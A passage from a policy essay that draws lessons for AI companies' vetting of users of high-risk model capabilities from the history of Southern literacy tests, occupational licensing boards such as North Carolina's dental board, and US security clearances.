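The registrar also marked the answers. One white applicant in Louisiana passed the interpretation test by writing "FRDUM FOOF SPETGH". In Forrest County, Mississippi, the registrar rejected six Black applicants with bachelor's degrees, three of whom also had master's degrees. According to vLex's *Literacy Test*, one official gave "Error in spilling" as the reason for rejecting a Black applicant.

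If the registrar failed the teacher, she had little recourse, because Louisiana had no effective procedure for preventing or correcting arbitrary decisions. The registrar could choose to test her orally, which would leave a judge little to examine. Her colleagues might hear what happened and decide not to apply. In *Louisiana v. United States* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted a finding that the test's mere existence had deterred Black citizens from trying to register, so a count of rejections would understate how many people the test excluded.

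Lawyers could prove all this only because many applicants had filled in forms, which let them compare a rejected form with an accepted one that contained worse mistakes. Even so, preparing a case sometimes took 6,000 hours of work. Warren reported that courts had found discrimination in all 26 suits that had reached final judgment in Alabama, Louisiana and Mississippi. This doesn't establish that every registrar cheated, because the Justice Department presumably sued where it expected to win. But in nearly all these cases the courts found a widespread pattern or practice, so the discrimination can't be explained as mistakes by a few officials.

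### A rule that Louisiana left unused for decades

About 44% of Louisiana's registered voters were Black when the state adopted its grandfather clause in 1898. The governor preferred the clause to the laws of Mississippi and South Carolina, which he thought left too much to the "arbitrary discretion" of officials. A delegate to the state's constitutional convention warned that an interpretation test would let registrars admit or exclude people as they pleased, and that the courts would have practically no power to stop them.

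Officials needed almost no discretion to apply the grandfather clause, since they only had to check dates and family relationships. But it sorted men by ancestry, which had nothing to do with their fitness to vote.

After the Supreme Court struck down a similar clause from Oklahoma in 1915, Louisiana adopted the kind of interpretation test that the delegate had warned about. From 1921 to 1944, Black people never made up more than 1% of the state's registered voters, but the new test did little to cause this. The Democratic Party let only white people vote in its primary, which was the only election that mattered, so few Black citizens tried to register and officials ignored the test. Many officials kept ignoring it after the Court ruled against white primaries in 1944. By March 1956, the Black share of registered voters had risen from 0.2% to about 15%.

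The state legislature then created a committee, known as the Segregation Committee, which worked with the white supremacist Citizens' Councils to run mandatory training for registrars on how to promote white political control. The committee and the councils also challenged names already on the rolls, which removed thousands of Black voters and almost no white ones. Registrars in at least 21 parishes (Louisiana's counties) started to use the interpretation test. Black registration in those parishes fell from 25,361 to 10,351 while white registration rose. Part of that fall may be due to the purges rather than the test.

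The test's wording was decades old when these registrars began using it. The legislature didn't need to write a discriminatory rule, because it could tell registrars how to use the discretion they already had, and a state board could dismiss any registrar at will. Anyone judging an AI gate should therefore look for powers the gatekeeper rarely uses, such as a right to withdraw access in its sole discretion.

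A federal court ruled against Louisiana's test in *United States v. State of Louisiana*, where Wisdom (1963) described it as a wall between registered voters and eligible Black citizens. The Supreme Court called the requirement "not a test, but a trap" when it upheld the decision in 1965.

### How much exclusion the tests caused

Literacy tests were one of several ways to keep Black citizens from voting, and in the early decades they were probably not the most effective. Jones and Walsh (2024) found that white Southerners first used political manipulation and extra-legal methods, which reduced Black turnout more than the later poll taxes and literacy tests did. A poll tax was a fee for voting, usually one or two dollars a year, which was a lot for a sharecropper with little cash.

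Naidu (2012), in *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South*, compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders between 1870 and 1920. Their farmland, labour markets and racial attitudes were probably similar, but their voting laws often differed. Each additional poll tax or literacy test reduced turnout by 8–22%, with the largest effect in elections for governor. The number of teachers per Black child also fell by 10–23%, while the ratio for white children didn't change significantly. The two kinds of law so often went together that Naidu couldn't reliably separate their effects, though he tentatively linked the fall in turnout to the poll tax.

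*Estimating Disenfranchisement in US Elections, 1870–1970* (Gray and Jenkins, 2024) is a longer study that covers every state. In the South, poll taxes were associated with a drop in turnout of about 18 percentage points and literacy tests with a drop of about 8. Outside the South, literacy tests made a difference of less than one point, which could easily be chance. Gray and Jenkins call their findings suggestive, since states did not adopt these laws at random. The contrast between regions fits what the courts found about Southern registrars, but it doesn't prove that a fair test would have been harmless, because outside the South most people could read and officials often applied the tests weakly.

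By 1960 the white primary had gone and poll taxes mattered less, so the literacy test had become the main legal obstacle to Black voting. NBER's *Valuing the Vote* (2012), a summary of research on the Voting Rights Act of 1965, puts Black registration in Mississippi at under 8% just before the Act. By 1967 Black registration was above 50% in every Southern state. Cascio and Washington (2012), the paper behind that summary, reports that between 1964 and 1968 average Black registration rose from 33.8% to 56.5% in the Southern states that had used literacy tests, and from 60% to 71.4% in the other Southern states. The former test states gained about 11 percentage points more. This difference is only a rough measure of the effect of ending the tests, because the Act also sent federal officials to register voters in some of those states.

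Cascio and Washington also found that after 1965, state governments shifted money toward counties with larger Black populations, more so where the Act had ended a literacy test. State aid per person grew by an extra 5% for every ten percentage points in the Black share of a county's population. For the average county in a former test state, this came to 12.4% over a decade and a half. Most of the aid was for education. Cascio and Washington cannot rule out every other explanation, but states with and without tests had followed similar trends before the Act. The economic historian Gavin Wright adds that surveys after the Act found more paved roads and street lights in Black neighbourhoods.

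The tests deprived Black citizens of schools and roads as well as the vote, and they were hard to abolish because the people they excluded couldn't vote out the officials responsible. Researchers whom an AI company turns away have a similar but milder problem. They have little influence over the admission rules, and the company hears mostly from the customers it accepted.

### The case for a fair literacy test

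In 1957 Louise Lassiter, a Black citizen of North Carolina, tried to register to vote and refused to take the state's literacy test. The law required her to read and write any section of the state constitution in English. On appeal, she argued that a state had no right to distinguish between literate and illiterate citizens. Gillman, Graber and Whittington explain in *American Constitutionalism* that she did not allege racial discrimination by the officials who ran the test, partly because the law was so new. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected her argument in *Lassiter v. Northampton County Board of Elections* (1959).

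Douglas, who wrote the opinion, was one of the Court's most liberal members. He reasoned that people follow campaigns in newspapers and books, so a state might conclude that only those who could read should vote. He wrote that literacy was neutral on race and sex, but acknowledged that illiterate people may be intelligent voters and that officials could use a test that looked fair to continue discrimination. The Court allowed states to require voters to be literate, without deciding whether North Carolina's registrars applied the requirement fairly.

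This position has some merit. Two examiners will usually agree on whether a person has read a sentence aloud and copied it correctly, but they may well disagree on whether the person has interpreted it correctly. The Court had already affirmed a ruling against an Alabama law that required voters to "understand and explain" the US Constitution. North Carolina also let Lassiter appeal, first to a county board that considered her application afresh and then to the state courts.

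Some tests outside the South were fairer too. Cascio and Washington cite the historian Alexander Keyssar, who wrote that an illiterate immigrant in New York or Massachusetts could gain the vote by learning to read, while education made no difference for a Black man in Alabama. A good way to check any admission test is to see whether applicants who learn the skill can then pass. If they still fail, the gatekeeper is testing for something else.

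But Lassiter had also raised a problem that a fair examiner couldn't fix. Registration was permanent in some counties, so people who had registered under North Carolina's old grandfather clause might still be voting without ever having taken the test. The Court left that question open, and by 1965 the problem had become one of the main reasons for getting rid of the tests altogether.

### Why Congress suspended the tests

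Congress had tried milder measures first. Laws passed in 1957, 1960 and 1964 let the Attorney General sue over discrimination, opened local voting records to federal lawyers and sped up trials. The 1964 law also required officials to presume that anyone with six years of schooling was literate. Still, Black registration in Mississippi rose only from 4.4% to 6.4% between 1954 and 1964. In Dallas County, Alabama, which includes Selma, four years of litigation raised the number of Black voters from 156 to 383, out of about 15,000 Black residents of voting age.

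When the government won a case, officials could change the rules. A federal appeals court ordered registrars in Forrest County to give Black applicants the help that white applicants had received and to overlook the same minor errors. Mississippi's legislature responded by requiring every new applicant to complete the form without help or error. The new rule treated all applicants alike, but the white voters who had benefited from the old leniency were already registered.

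Louisiana did something similar in August 1962. Under its new test, applicants drew one of ten cards, each with six multiple-choice questions, and had to answer four correctly. (The sheet of trick questions that circulates online as Louisiana's 1964 literacy test is of uncertain origin and is not good evidence of what registrars used.) The cards took away the registrar's choice of questions and most of the judgement in marking. But people already on the rolls, most of them white, didn't have to take the test. The U.S. Supreme Court expressed no opinion on the test itself but upheld an order postponing its use in the 21 parishes. The order covered everyone who had been old enough to register there under the old test, and it lasted until all voters had registered again, so that the new test would apply "alike to all or to none".

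Congress therefore had good reason to doubt that fairer tests would be enough. Even if every registrar became honest, unqualified white people who had already registered would keep their advantage. Congress considered making everyone register again but thought this too harsh on white citizens who had voted all their adult lives, so it suspended the tests instead. Warren observed that states that had let illiterate white people vote for years could hardly complain about illiterate Black people voting.

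The Voting Rights Act suspended tests in any state or county that had used one in November 1964 and where fewer than half of voting-age residents had registered or had voted in that year's presidential election. The ban also covered character requirements and vouchers. A state could reinstate its test only by convincing a federal court in Washington that it had not used such tests to discriminate in the previous five years. States and counties under the ban also needed federal approval for any new voting rule, which closed the loophole that Mississippi had used.

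In the worst areas, federal examiners could register voters themselves. They applied whatever state requirements remained, such as age and residence, and sent local officials a list of eligible people at least once a month. Anyone challenging a name had to do so within ten days and provide sworn statements from two people with personal knowledge of the facts. A hearing officer had to rule within 15 days, and the voter could vote in the meantime. By March 1966, examiners had worked in 37 counties and parishes across four states. Congress extended the ban on tests to the whole country in 1970.

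### Which features matter for an AI access test

Letting registrars choose the passage did a great deal of harm, but asking every applicant the same questions may be unwise for an AI company, because an attacker could rehearse the answers. One possible compromise is a random draw, as with Louisiana's cards, which makes the questions less predictable without letting the reviewer save the hard ones for people he dislikes.

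Reviewers should also record the questions, the answers and the reason for each decision. The voting cases depended on comparing what different applicants had written. Without these records, even an honest company couldn't tell whether its reviewers were treating people equally.

Exemptions for insiders are easy to overlook because they look like a courtesy to existing customers. Anthropic decided to move its Glasswing partners into its top tier without a new review. This is a mild example, since the partners had to meet security requirements when they joined. If the company believes newcomers should meet a higher standard, it should set a date for these partners to meet it too.

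An appeal needs to go to someone who doesn't answer to the people behind the original decision. Louisiana's registration board supervised the registrars and could dismiss them, so it was unlikely to correct a policy it was enforcing. Independence isn't enough if each appeal is slow and helps only one applicant, as the years of litigation in Selma showed. A successful appeal should lead the gatekeeper to review similar refusals.

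### Where the comparison with voting fails

Every adult citizen has a right to vote, so a state must justify turning anyone away, but nobody has a comparable right to a model that writes exploits or helps redesign a virus. Congress could abolish literacy tests and accept every voter they would have excluded because an illiterate voter endangers no one and, at worst, adds a poorly informed vote to thousands of others. But a company that stopped screening users of its most dangerous biological tools might help someone start a pandemic.

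Federal law let challenged voters vote until a hearing officer had ruled, because one doubtful vote does little harm. But a company can't reasonably give an applicant access to high-risk pathogen tools during an appeal, so it has more reason to decide quickly.

The comparison is closer for capabilities that free models already match, where a company could follow Congress and drop the test.

The motives differ too. Tillman and his allies wanted to disenfranchise Black citizens and said so at their convention. AI companies are responding to a real danger, and a security certificate is far more relevant to safe penetration testing than the Chickasaw School Fund was to voting. The history of literacy tests is therefore evidence of what a biased or obedient reviewer can do with a vague standard, whatever the people who wrote it intended, but it is not evidence that AI companies intend to discriminate.

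The Fifteenth Amendment restrains governments, not private companies. Some refused applicants might have a claim under other discrimination laws, but they couldn't count on the remedy that finally worked in Mississippi, where federal examiners replaced the local registrar in deciding who could register to vote.

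## Choosing who decides: what professional licensing boards show

Southern registrars served politicians who wanted Black citizens kept off the rolls. Most members of an American licensing board practise the trade they regulate, so they understand the work, but they may lose income when a cheaper competitor gets a licence. An AI company that vets security firms while selling its own security products has a similar conflict. Economists and lawyers have studied licensing boards for decades and have found cases where licensing saved lives or helped minority workers, as well as cases where it protected incumbents.

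### How a licensing board works

To license a trade, a state legislature bans practising it without a licence, describes it in general terms, and creates a board to fill in the details. North Carolina's law on dentists, *Article 2. Dentistry* in the state's General Statutes, gives public health, safety and welfare as its reasons. Few people would object to that purpose, but the board holds much of the practical power.

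A licensing board controls entry to a profession by setting the required schooling, experience and examinations. It also polices the scope of practice, the tasks that only licence holders may perform. A dental board that interprets this scope broadly can accuse someone who never claimed to be a dentist of practising dentistry illegally. Boards also discipline licence holders and can revoke their licences.

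A licence is stricter than a certificate, which limits who may use a trade's title but lets anyone do the work. The Hamilton Project's *Occupational Licensing and American Workers* puts the licensed share of the workforce at around 5% in the 1950s and nearly a quarter in 2015. *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (Kleiner and Krueger, 2013) found 29% using a survey designed for the purpose, while Freakonomics Radio gives a figure of about 20%. These estimates probably differ because surveys define a licence differently, but all are far above the 1950s figure.

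### Who holds the seats

Allensworth (2017), in *Foxes at the Henhouse*, reviewed the statutes for all 1,790 state licensing boards. The law required 1,515 of them (85%) to have a majority of members who held a licence issued by the board. About 78% could write their own rules.

Allensworth also read the minutes of more than 80 boards and found that practitioners often had more control than the statutes suggested. Connecticut's board for shorthand reporters had a public seat vacant for five years, which gave the reporters a majority at most meetings. On New Jersey's court reporting board, vacancies and absences gave practitioners a majority for every decision from 2014 onwards, and only two members attended some meetings. The public member of South Carolina's dental board couldn't vote on licensing examinations. These cases show that a seat for an outsider achieves little if nobody fills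 it or its holder can't vote on admissions. Allensworth could read only the minutes that boards had posted online, so the cases don't establish how common the problem is.

Trade associations can influence appointments too. *Choosing the Gatekeepers* (Slivinski, 2022) reports that in dozens of states the governor must choose some boards' industry members from a list supplied by the profession's association. Slivinski wrote it for the Pacific Legal Foundation, which sues licensing boards, but anyone can check the claim against state law. An association is unlikely to nominate a practitioner who thinks the profession's entry requirements are too strict.

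For *The Licensing Racket* (2025), Allensworth attended board meetings and interviewed more than 180 people involved in regulating 28 professions. Archbridge Institute's *Book Review* notes that she worked mostly in Tennessee and wrote mainly about doctors and lawyers. Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Professional Licensing Doesn't Work* summarises her argument that self-regulation risks restricting the market and enforcing standards poorly. A board can therefore be too hard on newcomers while being too easy on existing practitioners. A review of only the applicants it rejected would miss the incompetent doctors it allowed to keep practising.

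### Why incumbents restrict entry

The Chicago economists Milton Friedman and George Stigler gave the classic explanation. Suppose a new entry rule costs a million customers $10 each a year and 1,000 practitioners share the same total, gaining $10,000 each. That is enough to justify a trip to the state capital or a term on the board, but no customer will make that effort for $10. The people who would have entered the trade can't organise easily either, because many of them have already taken up other work.

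On this basis, Edlin and Haw (now Allensworth) argue in *Cartels by Another Name* that a board run by competitors can behave like a cartel, a group of rivals that agree to limit competition, and should face the same antitrust laws.

If the theory is right, licensed trades should have higher wages and fewer workers. But licensing could also raise wages by making practitioners better and customers more willing to pay. Higher pay is therefore weak evidence of capture unless quality has not improved.

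### Effects on wages and the number of workers

Kleiner and Krueger found that licensed workers earned about 18% more than comparable unlicensed workers, while the effect of government certification was much smaller. The theory predicts this difference, because a certificate doesn't stop competitors from working. But licensed workers may also be more able or ambitious in ways a survey can't detect. Blair and Chung (2018), in *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?*, put most estimates of the wage advantage at 6–15%, with more recent ones towards the lower end.

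Blair and Chung studied the number of workers. Like Naidu's study of voting laws, theirs compared neighbouring counties across state borders, in this case where one state licensed an occupation and the other didn't. Their equation, in slightly simplified notation, is

$$\log\frac{m_{oc}}{m_{rc}} = \theta \log\frac{w_{oc}}{w_{rc}} + \beta\,(L_{os} - L_{rs}) + \xi_o - \xi_r + \gamma_b$$

Here m is the share of workers in county c who have occupation o, compared with a reference occupation r, school teaching. w is wages, and L is 1 if state s licenses the occupation and 0 if it doesn't. The ξ terms capture how attractive each occupation is in general, and γ captures conditions common to both sides of border b. β is then the effect of the licence.

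Blair and Chung found that a licence reduced the relative number of workers by about 17% when they compared whole states and 27% when they compared border counties. These figures are logarithmic approximations, and the exact reductions are nearer 16% and 24%. The results barely changed when they used other reference occupations or data from later years. But the border counties lay in only 16 states and the District of Columbia, and the method doesn't measure how good the missing workers would have been.

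The results by race are less clear. Across whole states, licensing reduced the number of white men in an occupation by 15.2% and of Black men by 18.9%. In the border counties, the reduction for white men was about twice as large, while the estimate for Black men became a small increase that could easily be due to chance. The border samples for Black workers had fewer than a thousand observations each, so they can't show that licensing left Black workers unharmed.

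### Requirements that exclude one group

Averages can hide a licensing requirement that mainly affects one group. In 2006, Maya Federman, David Harrington and Kathy Krynski studied Vietnamese manicurists in US states with different licensing rules. The likelihood of finding a Vietnamese manicurist was 5.7 percentage points lower in states that required some English, and each additional 100 hours of required training lowered it by 4.5 points. English may help a manicurist read solvent warnings, but a state could test knowledge of those hazards in Vietnamese.

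In medicine, a stricter standard closed most of the schools that trained Black doctors. The American Medical Association, the main doctors' organisation, began inspecting and grading medical schools in the 1900s, and state licensing boards increasingly refused graduates of schools it graded poorly. In 1910 the educator Abraham Flexner published a survey of medical schools for the Carnegie Foundation. He found many badly equipped and recommended keeping only two of the seven Black schools, Howard and Meharry. The other five had closed by 1923.

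Kendall Campbell and colleagues estimated in 2020 how many doctors those five schools might have trained if they had stayed open and grown, based on the record of Black medical schools that survived. Depending on the rate of growth, the schools would have produced roughly 28,000 to 35,000 more graduates by 2019. Nobody can know whether they would have found the money to grow like that, and some might have closed even without Flexner.

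Flexner had reason to demand laboratories and scientific training, and many white schools closed too. But Black students had few other places to go, because most white schools wouldn't admit them. A gatekeeper that raises its standard should check whether applicants still have a way to meet it.

### The North Carolina dentists and the teeth whiteners

North Carolina's dental board had eight members. Dentists elected six practising dentists, hygienists elected one hygienist, and the governor appointed one member to represent consumers. No public official could remove an elected member, and fees from dentists and hygienists funded the board.

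Dentists in North Carolina began whitening teeth in the 1990s. From about 2003, salons and mall kiosks offered the service for less, and dentists began to complain to the state dental board. Rosch's 2011 opinion for the Federal Trade Commission, *In the Matter of the North Carolina Board of Dental Examiners*, describes complaints that often mentioned the low prices but rarely mentioned any harm to customers. Eight of the ten people who served on the board during the period had earned substantial fees from whitening.

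The board put a dentist in charge of its investigation, and neither the hygienist nor the consumer member took part. From 2006 it sent 29 whitening businesses and manufacturers at least 47 letters, many headed as orders to "cease and desist". In 2007 it started sending letters in response to complaints without investigating them. It also wrote to mall operators, asking them not to rent space to whiteners, and got the state's cosmetology board to warn beauticians. Non-dentists stopped offering the service.

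The board had no legal authority to order an unlicensed person to stop. It could ask a court for an injunction or refer the case to a prosecutor. It could also have proposed a formal rule on whitening, which an independent state commission would have reviewed. By sending the letters instead, the board avoided both the courts and the commission.

The dentists could reasonably argue that whitening counted as dentistry, because state law defined dentistry to include removing "stains, accretions or deposits" from teeth. But the Commission found extensive evidence that whitening by non-dentists was safe, and concluded that the board had unlawfully excluded competitors. It ordered the board to stop telling non-dentists that they could not offer whitening, and to tell everyone who had received a letter that they had a right to ask a state court for a ruling.

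### What the Supreme Court required

The board argued that it was exempt from federal antitrust law because it was a state agency. The Supreme Court had held since 1943 that the law doesn't apply to a state acting as a sovereign government. *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* reached the Court in 2014, and the board lost six to three in February 2015.

Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that a board controlled by "active market participants" is exempt only if the state has clearly expressed a policy of limiting competition and actively supervises how the board carries it out. He reasoned that professional ethics and financial interest can blend in ways that practitioners themselves find hard to notice, and he did not accuse the dentists of bad faith.

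Active supervision has four fixed requirements. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decision, not merely whether the board followed procedure, and must have the power to veto or change it. The supervisor must also make a decision, because an unused power to intervene isn't enough. The supervisor can't be active in the market. The Court said the other details depend on the circumstances.

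Justice Samuel Alito replied in dissent that the board was plainly a state agency, and that states had staffed medical and dental boards with practitioners since the nineteenth century. He thought they had good reason to, since a dental board of accountants would do less to protect dentists' income but would know little about dentistry. He also asked how many practitioners it takes to control a board, and whether an orthodontist who never whitens teeth has a stake in whitening. He added that regulators can be captured in many ways, so a test based on who sits on the board is crude.

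Alito's last point is right, but the majority's rule accommodates most of his concern about expertise, because a state can keep dentists on the board as long as somebody without a dental practice reviews what they do to competitors. The Commission's staff later answered his question about who counts as an active market participant. According to the National Law Review, they include anyone who holds the board's licence or provides a service the board regulates.

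### What the states did next

Some states added a supervisor for their licensing boards. *NC Dental Passed Legislation Impacting Boards of Accountancy* (2017), a list compiled by NASBA, the association of state accountancy boards, covers laws from nine states. Georgia gave its governor power to approve or veto board rules. Mississippi created a commission of the governor, the secretary of state and the attorney general to approve rules, but the commission does not review individual disciplinary cases. Ohio's reviewers look at any action that could raise prices or exclude competitors, except refusals of applicants who have broken the licensing rules. West Virginia's response included training its accountancy board in antitrust law and protecting the members from legal costs.

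Legislatures were much less willing to change who sits on the boards. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Guardians or Gatekeepers?* compared dental boards before the ruling and ten years after. No state had reduced practitioners' control. Georgia, Michigan and North Dakota had added practitioner seats, and Texas had cut its public seats from five to two. On average, practitioners held about 85% of the seats. The ruling allows a practitioner majority under active supervision, so the foundation goes too far in describing almost all of these boards as violating the Court's standard. To find out whether the boards comply, someone would have to examine each state's supervision.

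People who believed a board had excluded them also began to sue. By 2017 Allensworth had counted suits against thirteen boards, including one by a telemedicine company over a Texas rule requiring doctors to meet patients in person first. Wilson, Watson and Batalden (2022) see the same pattern in a later suit against members of California's dental board by SmileDirectClub, which sold teeth aligners by post.

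Alabama passed one of the nine laws in 2016, requiring review of proposed board rules that might reduce competition. The Commission still had to challenge the state's dental board over a rule that required a dentist to be on site for certain teeth-alignment services. The board agreed to drop the requirement, according to Empower Mississippi's *Licensing boards can’t adopt anti-competitive rules*. Reviewing new proposals may do little about restrictions already in force, so a supervisor also needs to examine old rules and how a board applies them.

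### Midwives, minority workers and the value of a signal

Licensing can also protect the public, as its supporters promise. In the early twentieth century, midwives delivered many American babies, and a number of states and cities began to require licences. In a 2020 study, Mark Anderson and colleagues compared places that adopted these laws at different times between 1900 and 1940. They found that requiring a licence reduced maternal deaths from childbirth by roughly 7%. Some of the doctors who supported such laws competed with midwives for patients, so a rule can protect the public even when it benefits an incumbent. The requirements covered skills and hygiene that directly affected whether mothers survived. It is harder to claim such a direct link to safety for the dentists' campaign against kiosks.

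In 2009, Marc Law and Mindy Marks examined how licensing affected minority workers. They compared the shares of Black and female workers in several occupations before and after individual states introduced licensing between 1870 and 1960. Licensing laws seldom reduced those shares, and they often helped Black workers in occupations where customers found it hard to judge a worker's quality.

This result is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of capture theory, which predicts that a licence will be used against those least able to resist. One explanation is that customers who assumed Black workers were less skilled might accept a state licence as evidence that they were wrong. But the result is an average over particular occupations, so it doesn't rule out discrimination by particular boards or through particular requirements. It is also compatible with what happened to the Black medical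 schools, where students lost the means of earning the credential.

Blair and Chung (2025) tested a modern version of the same idea in *Job Market Signaling Through Occupational Licensing*. Many employers can't easily find out whether an applicant has a criminal record, and some respond by avoiding Black men. If a state bars people with felony convictions from an occupation, an employer can infer that a licence holder probably has none. The study found that Black men gained most from licences of this kind, particularly at small businesses and in states with "ban-the-box" laws, which restrict employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Their 2017 draft, *Occupational Licensing Reduces Racial and Gender Wage Gaps*, reported that licensing narrowed the wage gap between white and Black men by 43%. The summary of the published version keeps the conclusion but omits that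 number, so it is safer to rely on the direction of the effect than on its size.

The licence signal helps Black men without a criminal record because the state denies licences to people who have one, including people whose offences had nothing to do with the job. An employer who checked each applicant fairly would not need to rely on that signal.

### When a credential opens doors

Blair and Chung (2020), in *A Model of Occupational Licensing and Statistical Discrimination*, show why it matters how hard a credential is to get. If a licence takes no effort or expense, everyone will get one and it screens out no one, while a licence that is impossibly hard to get excludes everyone. Between these extremes, a licence is informative if it is harder to get for the people it is meant to exclude.

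A high fee is a poor way to separate honest applicants from criminals, because a ransomware gang can afford an examination more easily than a self-taught tester in Nairobi can. A long public record of reporting software flaws to the companies affected is better evidence. To build one, a criminal would have had to give up the chance to sell or use those flaws. An honest researcher gives up much less, since she would have reported them anyway.

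A credential therefore helps outsiders get access when it replaces a guess based on their name, nationality or employer, and when they have a realistic way to earn it. The virologist at the unknown institute in Ghana could benefit from a respected biosafety qualification, as Black workers did from some licences, because it would give a reviewer something to rely on besides the institute's reputation. But if the only approved course were in Maryland and required a visa, the qualification would exclude her more firmly than a sympathetic reviewer would.

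### A vendor that competes with its applicants

Suppose a start-up sells a tool that finds flaws in customers' code and wants to build it on Anthropic's strongest model. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which does similar work. If Anthropic refuses, the start-up can't tell whether the reviewer was worried about misuse or about competition. Even a delay could lose the start-up customers.

Unlike the dentists, who earned nothing from whitening kiosks, an AI company earns money whenever an approved customer uses its model. It therefore has a commercial interest in admitting most applicants, perhaps even a large customer with weak security. The risk of exclusion falls mainly on firms whose products compete with its own. Anyone auditing its access decisions should look for unusually strict treatment of rivals and unusually lenient treatment of big spenders.

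The company also defines the scope of practice, because it chooses what the public model refuses. If it restricted a task that rival products depended on but still offered the results through its own product, it would gain an advantage without rejecting any applications. Offering only the results may be the safest way to release a dangerous capability, as Anthropic argued when it let customers see Mythos's findings without prompting the model. But the company benefits from that argument even if it is correct, so it shouldn't be the only judge of it.

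The Supreme Court's requirements for state supervision don't bind a private AI company, but they translate into a usable standard for an outside reviewer:

| Requirement for a licensing board | Equivalent for an AI company's gate |
|---|---|
| Review the substance of the decision | The reviewer sees the application and the actual reason for refusal |
| Have power to veto or change it | The reviewer can overturn the refusal or grant a lower tier |
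| Actually decide | Refusals of competitors go to the reviewer automatically |
| Have no active part in the market | The reviewer doesn't work for the AI company or for a security vendor |

The last requirement rules out a panel of established partners. Companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks know the field well, but they would be judging applicants who compete with them for customers. They could advise on technical questions, as dentists can on dentistry, and leave the decision to someone else. An internal safety team that doesn't report to the sales department would be better than a reviewer who does, but its employer would still be in the market.

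An outside reviewer who can order admission might let in a dangerous applicant whom the company had rightly distrusted. For the riskiest tiers, it may be better to let the reviewer overturn a refusal and send the case to different company staff, with a deadline for a new decision. The company would keep final responsibility for safety but could not refuse the applicant again for a commercial reason.

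Antitrust law is unlikely to help refused applicants much. The dentists had acted together, and American law treats an agreement among competitors much more severely than one company's choice of customers. A single AI company can usually refuse to deal with a rival unless the refusal helps it gain or keep a monopoly. But if several companies agreed on whom to exclude, they would look more like the dental board. Anyone who builds the shared exclusion lists that Feldman and colleagues propose would need to limit them to evidence of misuse and keep commercial staff away from them.

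### Certificates sold by private bodies

An AI company can avoid some of its own conflict of interest by relying on outside credentials, as Anthropic does with OSCP and CREST, but this may only move the conflict to the certifier. A private certifier earns money from its courses and examinations, and earns more if a gatekeeper makes them compulsory. It may be tempted to raise its prices or pass more people, whichever earns more. Neither change would necessarily make the certificate better evidence that someone can be trusted with an exploit-writing model.

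Membership bodies create a different problem because applicants may need support from competitors to join. FIRST, another body whose judgement Anthropic relies on, has traditionally asked applicants for sponsorship from existing members. Relying on such a body can shut people out even if the gatekeeper does not want to exclude anyone, as happened with medical schools. State boards relied on a doctors' association to grade the schools, and students lost access to the profession when those schools closed.

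The safest course is to accept several kinds of proof from bodies with different interests, including at least one that costs little, such as a recent CVE credit, which Anthropic accepts from firms. A gatekeeper could also ask certifiers to publish their prices and pass rates, and could stop accepting a certificate if its holders proved no more trustworthy than other applicants.

Credentials are also more useful when several gatekeepers recognise them. Janna Johnson and Morris Kleiner, cited by Blair and Chung, found that state-specific licences reduced workers' movement between states by 36%, while national licences had no negative effect. Today a firm approved by Anthropic must apply separately to OpenAI. A common credential would spare small firms the second set of paperwork and make it easier to leave a vendor that treats them badly. Each company would still need to make its own decision,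 so that a mistake by the issuing body didn't exclude an applicant everywhere.

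## Judging and expelling individuals: what security clearances show

A licensing board mostly decides whether an applicant can do the work. An official deciding on a US security clearance has to predict whether the applicant would betray secrets they haven't yet seen, and may later have to decide whether to revoke the clearance. AI companies face the same two decisions when they vet a penetration tester or a virologist. The clearance system handles most ordinary cases in a fairly orderly way. Its worst injustices came from vague standards of character, prejudice written into the rules, and officials who used the system against their opponents.

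### How the US government decides on a clearance

People cannot apply for a security clearance on their own. According to guidance from RAND, a non-profit research organisation, an applicant must be a US citizen, and a government agency must sponsor her for a job that requires classified access. She fills in a long questionnaire about her homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and police record. She may receive an interim clearance after an initial screening. Investigators then check her answers against records and, where the job requires it, interview her and people who know her.

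An adjudicator, the official who makes the decision, compares the file with 13 guidelines. Agencies have used the same guidelines since June 2017, when a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) took effect. They cover allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, money, alcohol, drugs, mental health, crime, handling of protected information, outside activities and computer use. Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that reduce it. For instance, a large debt is less of a concern if it came from a medical emergency and the applicant is paying it off.

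An adjudicator decides whether someone is an acceptable risk by weighing all the reliable information about her, good and bad, rather than by adding up points. *The Adjudicative Process* (2021), a fact sheet from the Defense Department's vetting agency, DCSA, calls this the "whole-person concept". Any doubt that remains counts against her.

Vetting continues after approval. Automated checks of criminal, financial and other records, known as continuous vetting, have largely replaced reinvestigations every five or ten years. If a check shows that an employee has been arrested, the agency can suspend her access at once. Before revoking her clearance, it normally sends her a statement of reasons, and she can reply and appeal. The Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992) sets out a separate procedure for employees of private contractors, who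 can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge.

Formal refusals are uncommon. *An Examination of Racial, Ethnic, and Gender Disparities in DON's Personnel Security* (Lo, Ciani and colleagues, 2023) covers 420,600 people in or working for the US Navy and Marine Corps whose eligibility came up for decision between 2017 and 2019. Adjudicators approved 93.5% and refused or revoked eligibility for 0.5%. The other 6% had no final decision, for example because their cases were pending or they had left the job. Some of them may have given up because they expected a refusal, so 0.5% probably underestimates how many people the process turned away.

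### What "reliability" leaves to the adjudicator

Executive Order 12968, which has governed access to classified information since 1995, requires a personal history that shows loyalty, "strength of character, trustworthiness, honesty, reliability, discretion, and sound judgment". If two engineers each forget to list an uncle in Lebanon, an adjudicator might see one omission as a slip and the other as concealment, and could defend either conclusion as a judgement about reliability.

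Piquado, Beaghley and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Potential for Racial Bias in the Security Clearance Process*, looked for points where bias might hold back Black Americans. Adjudicators may favour people like themselves, look for evidence that confirms a first impression, or judge someone by the supposed average of her group. The records they review can also be biased. If police arrest Black people more often for the same drug use, an adjudicator who applies the same standard to everyone will still refuse more of them.

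The modern guidelines limit these problems by listing specific conduct and what might excuse it. For most of the Cold War the standard was vaguer, and homosexuality was one of the few things it listed.

### Executive Order 10450 and the dismissal of gay employees

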